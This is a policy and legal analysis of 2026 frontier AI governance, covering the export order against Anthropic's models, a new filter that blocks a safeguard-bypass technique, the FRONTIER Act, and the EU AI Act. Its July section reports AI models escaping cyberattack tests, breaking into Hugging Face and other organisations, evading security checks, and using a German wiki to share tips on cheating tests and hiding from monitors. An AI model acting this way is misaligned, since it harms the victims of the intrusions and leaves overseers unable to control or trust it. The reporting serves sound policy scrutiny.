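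Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that in one case Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, a fact missing from the first statement. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

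Anthropic's account is more convincing because the company names models that outsiders can test, while the government has published no evidence. But Anthropic wanted its product available again, and the claim that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so on the public evidence the order produced a small gain in safety and some inconvenience for ordinary programmers.

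The order also took Mythos 5 away from people using it for defence. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Two weeks without the model probably delayed some repairs.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a regulation. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

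The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, however, that it is a considerable stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of technology. The user receives the answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

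The government could reply that rivals with access to a model can slowly copy it through distillation, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. It is hard to see why the rules should treat distillation differently.

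Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all answers to foreigners only if Fable's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

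Export law applies more easily to model weights, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, so a control on them would have affected only its foreign employees. The Biden administration added weights to the control list shortly before leaving office, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Its members evidently doubted that existing law covered such use.

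Even the rule Lutnick cited was an odd choice. It concerns military intelligence in a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied equally to civilians in other countries, such as a nurse in Canada.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again without knowing whether it is lawful.

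### What a statute could have provided

A statute on unsafe models would normally set out when officials may act and how a company can respond. The most important thing missing in June was a published standard for how serious a weakness must be before the government steps in. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a weakness by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion.

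Anthropic also got no written reasons, so it had to guess which finding had caused the order. It had no formal hearing to see the evidence and respond before the order took effect. But if Sacks is right, officials at least warned the company and gave it a choice.

Anthropic also had no independent appeal. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. The export control law of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, though a company can still argue that officials acted beyond their powers. The EU's emergency procedure is also fast, but the European Commission can use it only if it finds an apparent breach of a published law.

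### The request to OpenAI

The government restricted OpenAI's next models without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the models, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the government cleared the release in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

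OpenAI's case went better than Anthropic's because the testing came before the general release and no customer lost a product they already relied on. But OpenAI's participation was hardly voluntary, since it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models after reportedly refusing a request. Quartz (2026) points out that the government's list of approved customers went beyond the voluntary reviews that Trump had announced on 2 June.

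### Executive orders before the letter

President Biden had also used a law written for another purpose. His order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. It did not let the government block a model. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

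Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was milder than his staff had planned. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of compulsory testing, which the White House scrapped in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order told officials to develop a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

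The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to ask whether a model was covered and to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could then choose those partners together with officials.

This test avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds because it measures an ability directly. But it measures only one kind of ability, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to make biological weapons. The threshold is also classified, so developers can't check it when they plan a training run.

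The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later Lutnick demanded a licence. This did not formally contradict the order, because the statement applies only to that section and does not affect export law. But Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had in effect put this one model through the kind of approval process that the section said it did not authorise.

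A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published it in September. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn from them, but this doesn't justify withholding the rules on how long officials may hold a model or how a company can object.

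### CAISI and the idea of an industry watchdog

CAISI began under Biden in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that CAISI's scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. They did much of the technical work in June and July, although the June order had the NSA decide which models to cover. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI was also not part of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI that the White House announced in July.

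The office has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left in the spring after less than a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, took part in the June talks with Anthropic and resigned in July without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, then took over as acting director. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, so excluding former employees would further weaken a small office.

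*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from July that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for those firms, inspects them and fines them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for a similar body for frontier AI. Such a body could pay salaries closer to the industry's and change its tests faster than a government agency can.

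The comparison also shows that an AI watchdog would need a statute and government oversight. Federal law effectively requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Without a statute, an AI watchdog could expel a developer but could not stop it from releasing a model, and the watchdog's largest members would have considerable influence over its rules. The companies' September accord with Trump did not create a watchdog.

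### Acting fast without Congress

The order is good evidence that the government can act quickly when it wants to. Anthropic disabled both models within hours, had a new filter within weeks and promised officials earlier access to future models. Congress has tried for three years to pass a frontier AI law without success. The lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describing a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. If the weakness had been as serious as Sacks believed, holding a month of hearings first could have been disastrous.

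The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as ports and serial numbers. This is a very serious problem for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, but less of a problem for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can turn it off.

But the order worked so well partly by accident, because it restricted only foreigners and Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality. With such a check, Anthropic could have kept Fable running for every American, including criminals. A developer that expects another such order now has a reason to build one. An export licence also does not restrict a company's American staff from using a dangerous model internally.

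Speed also depended on Anthropic's willingness to comply before disputing the order. A company with less to lose in Washington might have gone to court that weekend, and it could well have won on the legal arguments, leaving officials without their emergency tool while they still needed it.

Without published criteria, it is also impossible to rule out favouritism. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and their request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider worry about cyberattacks. But a company that suspects officials of holding a grudge will be slower to tell them about its next problem.

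Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The company repeated the point while complying with the order. Businesses rarely ask for a law to let the government properly exercise a power it has just used badly, and this request makes the case for a statute stronger than the case for relying on letters.

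A statute could still let officials act immediately. For example, they could suspend a model for 14 days by giving written reasons, but would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. In June, that period would have ended on the 26th, the day Commerce began to ease the controls anyway. Some of the bills before Congress include emergency powers.

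## The July 2026 test escapes and the gaps they exposed

The June export order dealt with models that customers were already using. In July it emerged that AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests run by the models' developers. It is much less clear which laws apply during such tests.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, without the safeguards it uses for customers. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release.

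Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. "Escape" is a loose word for these cases, because a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they were offline.

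| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic incidents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
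| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops its cyberattack tests and finds the incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic begins notifying the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incidents |

The May and June dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which The Next Web summarises in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

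More cases came out in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a largely dormant German wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests. They did so for about two months, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

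### Who had to be told, and who could order a halt

Nolan writes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose what had happened. California's frontier law was the only one in force in July, and its narrow definition of an incident very probably excluded the break-in. The clause on models that deceive their developer came closest to applying, because outside reviewers found that OpenAI's agents had evaded automated security checks. But the clause also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could easily have disputed that it did. Two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer.

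Ordinary computer-crime law also fits these cases poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge a model, so they would have to show that someone at the company meant the break-in to happen. Anthropic's staff thought their tests were offline. OpenAI's staff had known since May that models were reaching the internet, which looks careless, but the act punishes reckless damage only when the access was intentional. Victims can sue under the act and ask for an injunction, but they too must prove a violation. A negligence claim would probably be easier to prove, but victims could bring one only after the damage was done.

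State attorneys general have broader powers to investigate. The Next Web reports that fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. California's lawsuit followed in November.

Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

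Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July, the day before it disclosed them publicly. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before their public disclosures, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether either company met its deadline.

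| Law | Duty to report the July incidents | Power to order a halt in July |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the AI Office, within five days under the code; disputed for unreleased models | None; enforcement began on 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | Very probably none | None |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | None | A court, if a victim sued and proved a violation |

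In practice, the companies themselves decided what to stop. OpenAI deactivated its prototype, and Anthropic suspended all its cyberattack tests. A bill introduced in Congress that week would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

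Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before developers place them on the market or put them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion.

The Commission has described its position in at least three ways. One official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico quotes the statement in Italian). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the law could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The Commission also told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its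 retirement. On that last view, the Act would apply even if the model never left the test.

The objection, which Küsters sets out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that Article 2(8) excludes the test because it was internal and the main model was unreleased. The duty to report incidents falls on providers of models on the market, and he concludes that the incident had no clear reporting channel to the AI Office. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly describes the Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not cover the testing phase.

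The official's version has little support in the text of Article 2(8), which does not say that the exemption ends when a test causes harm. The article does make an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. A developer that doesn't know its model has escaped is not running such a trial, even if the model attacks a real company.

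Another provision does depend on effects in Europe. It applies the Act to foreign providers of AI systems whose output "is used in the Union". But it covers systems rather than general-purpose models, and it would be odd to say that a company "used" an attack on its own servers. The effect on the EU market would also have to be proved. Hugging Face is an American company, and months later the Commission was still asking whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

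The lawyers' reading also has problems, because the exemption covers only testing before release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If GPT-5.6 was still taking part in the attack after its release, Article 2(8) does not protect OpenAI for that model's share. The exemption may also not protect Anthropic, which released Mythos 5 in June and has not said when that model's incident took place. OpenAI can reply that the unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack.

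Article 55's duty to assess risks from a model's development would also have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. The two provisions are consistent if a developer that releases a model must be able to show that it also managed the risks while building it. But that reading still doesn't cover a prototype the developer never releases.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, offers a way to cover some of these models. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote before the incidents came to light. The argument runs as follows:

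1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. A recital to the Act treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.
3. A model that a company's European staff use in an internal coding tool may therefore be on the market, even if no customer ever sees it.

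If OpenAI had used its prototype in this way before the test, the testing exemption would no longer have applied. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

OpenAI might rely instead on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and compares it with the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means small quantities under controlled conditions. A test that ends on another company's servers would hardly meet that standard. But the AI Act does not define "scientific research", so a court could reject the comparison.

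The lawyers' reading of the text is probably right for a prototype that a company has tested but never used or sold. The Commission has a much better case over models that were already on the market, or that the company later released without properly assessing the risks of testing them.

Article 2(8) also says that exempt testing must comply with other EU law, so rules on cybersecurity and data protection still apply. Suing for damages is less straightforward because, as Gori notes, a manufacturer can argue under the EU's Product Liability Directive that a product left its control without its consent. The EU has also dropped its plans for separate AI liability rules.

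### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission has acted as if the reporting duty covers test escapes. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki. It may accept the Commission's reading, or it may have preferred to avoid a legal fight. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it on time.

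On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the office had sent requests, again without naming the recipients. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's scientific panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

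The Commission sent two requests to each company and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had neither announced formal proceedings nor fined either company.

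Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is a more promising case than one based on the escapes themselves, because the Commission would not have to show that the Act began to apply when a model reached the internet. It could also avoid a timing problem. The known July incidents took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, and the companies would surely object to penalties for earlier conduct, but a risk assessment that was still inadequate after that date would be a current violation.

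Political concerns may determine whether the Commission tests this theory. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

### Rules for products and risks before release

Product laws usually start to apply when a product is sold, because that is when strangers are exposed to its dangers. An unsold car can hurt only a few people near the test track, but an AI model with internet access can attack a company on another continent before it is sold.

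Some risks are probably highest before release. When developers test their newest models, they ask them to carry out attacks and often remove the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. They can also use a model internally long before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. But release gives millions of people access, including criminals, so the risk of deliberate misuse is usually greater afterwards. A good law would have to cover both periods, with different duties for each.

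The EU had reasons for exempting research. A recital to the EU AI Act refers to innovation and the freedom of science, and a developer can hardly document a model's abilities before testing them. The tests that went wrong were also meant to reveal dangerous abilities, so a rule that made testing too legally risky could leave everyone knowing less about those abilities. This is a good argument against requiring a licence for every experiment, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to check that a test is offline, monitor it and report accidents.

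Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. OpenAI chose its own reviewers, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, and set the terms of their review. Nolan reports that the review covered roughly the week of the break-in and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and that the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, points out that such groups rely on the company's goodwill for future access.

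The threshold for reporting also needs revision. The agents on the German wiki stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applies to them. But they were sharing ways to cheat and to hide from human monitors, and a regulator would want to know that before a more serious incident. A duty to report also does little good if the developer hasn't noticed anything, and in this case outside researchers exposed the activity.

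Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify the reporting of test accidents through guidance or the code of practice. That would be quick, but guidance can't remove an exemption from a regulation. Legislators could add a sentence to Article 2(8) that ends the exemption once a model reaches a computer outside the test, which would put the official's reading into law. The change still wouldn't cover the theft of an unreleased prototype's weights or risky internal use that never reaches an outside system. California's law already requires large developers to plan for both.

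## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in Congress, would cover models both before and after their release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By 5 December neither the House nor the Senate had voted on it. It will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January unless it becomes law first.

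### From one draft to twelve bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published for comment on 4 June. According to the legal research group LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its cyber abilities had motivated her to join him.

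The 269-page draft covered much more than safety. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials, new survey questions about AI use, and $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated several earlier bipartisan bills.

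The most disputed part was a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Senior Democrats, including Ted Lieu of California, who had led the House AI task force with Obernolte, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

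The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft passed the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

By 17 September none of the twelve bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a recombined package in December. A group of 107 Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 16 September to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

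Splitting the draft let one committee approve the easier parts quickly. But it also left the safety rules in a separate bill, without the research and education measures that might have attracted more votes. The Energy and Commerce Committee does not appear to have held the hearing Obernolte wanted. In *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that he still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before 3 January.

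### Who the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 training operations and counts them the same way. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional ones.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
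|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

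The spending test helps the bill cover a rich startup before it has many customers. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a safety framework under the bill but not under California's law. However, a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties.

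A more serious problem is that the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post the bill creates, could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The under secretary would have to take better algorithms into account, but these are a reason to lower the threshold. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below 10^26. Only Congress could extend the bill to cover such models.

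The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage. It also covers such harm caused through help with cyber weapons.

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

As in California, a large developer would write its own safety framework and then have to follow it. But the under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Demanding requirements would prevent a company from reducing its duties by promising little, but if they only listed topics to cover, the federal rules would be much like California's.

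The bill's incident rules are stronger than California's because the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted if the models involved were above the compute threshold. OpenAI could still have disputed that, because the bill does not define "loss of control".

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the under secretary. This period would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it could not gain time by delaying its own conclusion. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

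Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has copied the weights of its best model. Its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but it files the report 20 days late. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation:

20 × $1 million = $20 million

Under California's law the company would owe nothing. A $20 million penalty would be a weak deterrent for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in about three and a half hours. But the maximum penalty grows over time, and hiding the theft for a year could cost $365 million. The US attorney general or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue for the penalty.

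A company that hides an incident may be caught only if an employee speaks up. The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the gap, because any member of the public could report a safety incident in confidence. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which has been waiting in another committee since May 2025.

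### How the licensed verifiers would work

The bill's most original idea is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess the largest developers. The yearly auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois audits do not. The process has five steps:

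1. An organisation applies for a licence and explains how it would test developers. The under secretary must find that its methods are adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and uncensored records.
3. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.
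4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended changes, and the verifier has seven more to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The bill does not clearly require a developer to make the changes its verifier recommends, although the under secretary's regulations might. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

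Verifiers would also apply an odd standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $20 billion. If the verifier accepts that the model will bring $30 billion in benefits, the model passes, though few people would knowingly agree to a 1% chance of a disaster that size. Weighing risks against benefits is normal in regulation, and a standard of zero risk would ban every frontier model. But the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, and experts in testing models have no special skill in forecasting economic gains.

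### Whether auditors paid by developers can be independent

The developer would choose and pay its verifier. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, and could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. Verifiers would also have a legal right of access, which METR and other evaluators now lack.

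Fathom argues that competition between verifiers will improve their methods faster than fixed rules could. This may be true of the methods, but the verifiers' customers are the developers, who may prefer a verifier that is easy to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The threat of losing a licence works best when failures are frequent and visible, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could stay in business for years.

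Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied several hundred factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported that a factory's pollution was just within the legal limit when it was well above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and AI safety is much harder to measure than pollution. But the results are a good reason to doubt that rules on conflicts of interest are enough while a company still picks its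 own auditor.

The FRONTIER Act has one element of the Gujarat system, the power to check a verifier's work. The government could add the others by assigning verifiers and paying them from a fee on developers. Under the Act, the government would already collect a fee from large developers to cover the cost of registering them.

The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since a single claim could bankrupt a small organisation and few would enter the market unprotected. But a negligent verifier would owe its victims nothing. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misleading the government but sets no fine for doing so.

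Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made during development. The bill would require companies and verifiers to keep their assessment reports for five years, but it has no detailed rules on what a developer must record while training and testing a model. A verifier who arrives months later can therefore examine only what the company wrote down.

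### Whether there are enough verifiers

Probably fewer than ten companies would be large enough to need a verifier. If there were eight, they would need at least 16 reports a year in total, which a few organisations could write. A shortage of experts is more likely than a shortage of organisations, because a good assessment needs specialists in biological weapons, hacking and model training, and AI companies can pay them more. A verifier may subcontract specialised work, but it would still be drawing on the same limited pool of specialists. A strict view of independence would also exclude many former employees of AI laboratories.

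The bill seems designed with this problem in mind. Congress's audit office would have to report every year on how many verifiers there were and whether they had enough capacity. The duty to hire a verifier would not begin until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on work, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

Even without a shortage, the system would be slow to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first verifier then got its licence in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until that September. The simpler compliance audits would start by March 2028.

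### Emergency orders

The June order against Anthropic relied on a law written for exports. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The secretary would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency by explaining why in writing. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days. This provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding based on facts and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

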